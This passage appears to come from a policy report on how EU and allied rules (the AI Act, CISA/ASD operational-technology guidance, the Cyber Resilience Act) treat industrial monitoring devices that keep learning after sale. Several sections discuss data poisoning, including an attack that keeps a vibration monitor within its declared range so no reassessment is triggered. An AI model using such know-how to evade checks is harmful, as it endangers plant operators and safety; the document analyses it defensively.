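The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components used to supply water, gas and electricity, and AI in certain products that already need outside safety approval. A monitor that shuts down a pump to prevent an accident at a waterworks would probably be high-risk, but one that only advises a technician to order a new bearing probably would not.

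Three provisions of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deal with learning after sale.

Article 15(4) requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also deal with any loops that remain. The Act does not specify how much reduction is enough. The vibration monitor has such a loop, since its decision about whether a reading is normal also determines whether it learns from that reading. The article would apply even without an attacker, because ordinary errors can feed back in the same way.

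Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and other attacks specific to AI. False readings during a learning session seem to count as data poisoning, because the device trains on them. But the article doesn't specify what share of the data a device must assume to be false. A monitor could resist an attacker who controls 5% of the readings and fail against one who controls 10%. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also may not cover an employee who is allowed to start the training and does it dishonestly.

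Article 43(4) has much the same purpose as the FDA's plans. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment if its maker substantially modifies it. But if the system keeps learning, changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as a substantial modification.

This favours limited learning. A maker can easily declare that the monitor's average will stay between 1.6 and 2.4 mm/s and describe the tests for each update. Describing in advance everything a freely learning network might do would be much harder. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be, so a maker might declare only the update method, or a range so wide that it allows almost any result.

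The exemption may also cover a poisoned device. The attacker who raised the alarm level to 4.5 kept the monitor within its declared range. On a plain reading, the monitor hasn't undergone a substantial modification, so Article 43(4) wouldn't require a new assessment. The maker would have to find the problem through monitoring after sale, which the European Union requires for high-risk systems partly because of the risks from systems that continue to "learn".

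These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, 2 August 2028. Makers have more time to work out what "as far as possible" means, but devices they sell in the meantime may stay in use for many years.

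### Guidance for industrial control

Factories, power stations and waterworks use operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises operators on using AI in these settings but creates no legal duties. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published it in December 2025 with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

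CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to set safe limits for equipment, record each AI component's inputs and outputs, and keep a backup of a known good state that they can restore. If the AI performs too badly, the plant should return to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies are especially cautious about AI that changes control logic, the instructions that run the equipment. For these changes, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement in the decision. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's results against other evidence, including their own senses.

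This advice suits a learning device well because a fixed limit, a second sensor and a person who can hear a worn bearing all remain useful when the model has learned something false. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to ask for the ability to turn AI features on or off, which would let the owner stop a monitor from learning while strangers are on site.

The advice is less specific about updates. Operators should keep refining models with new data from the plant while watching for data poisoning, but Kravchik and colleagues' attacks used such new data. An operator would need a way to tell a real change from a false one, and the known good state doesn't provide it. A learning monitor's state from last month is known only to have worked then. It might already contain the start of a slow attack, or be out of date because the bearing has worn.

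The agencies' examples also suggest that they mainly have simpler devices in mind. For local controllers they describe small, pre-trained models, and their detailed example is a system that recommends maintenance and has read-only access to the plant's data. They acknowledge that international AI standards mostly concern office computing. Engineers get little help deciding how many bad updates a controller should tolerate or how many snapshots to keep.

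### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software generally, so it can apply to a vibration monitor even if the monitor is too simple to count as AI. Under the European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), most of the Act's rules apply from 11 December 2027, but Article 14, on reporting, has applied since 11 September 2026.

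Under Article 14, a manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that it learns attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). It must send the first report within 24 hours of learning of the problem. The duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies (Freshfields, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026*, 2026). This matters for monitors because many have been on machines for years.

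From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to protect stored data, programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised, and let users return a product to its original state. Every owner will therefore have at least the crudest form of rollback, a full reset.

The first duty fits an intruder who rewrites a monitor's average much better than it fits one who plays a sound at the sensor. In the loudspeaker attack, the approved software made the change during a training session the owner had started. A lawyer could argue that the owner authorised learning, but not from false signals. The maker could reply that the device worked as designed.

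The same doubt affects reporting. A password flaw is plainly a vulnerability, and the maker can fix it. It is less clear whether an update rule is vulnerable if enough false readings can shift it, since every learning rule responds to its data to some extent. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026, with practical examples. An example about poisoned sensor data would help makers of learning devices.

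A maker must also know about an attack before it can report one. If an owner sends back a monitor that missed a failing bearing, and the maker replaces it without examining what it had learned, neither will find out whether somebody poisoned it. Makers who keep signed snapshots could check for poisoning. If they did so routinely after serious failures, the reports under Article 14 might begin to show how often attackers use these methods on devices in service.
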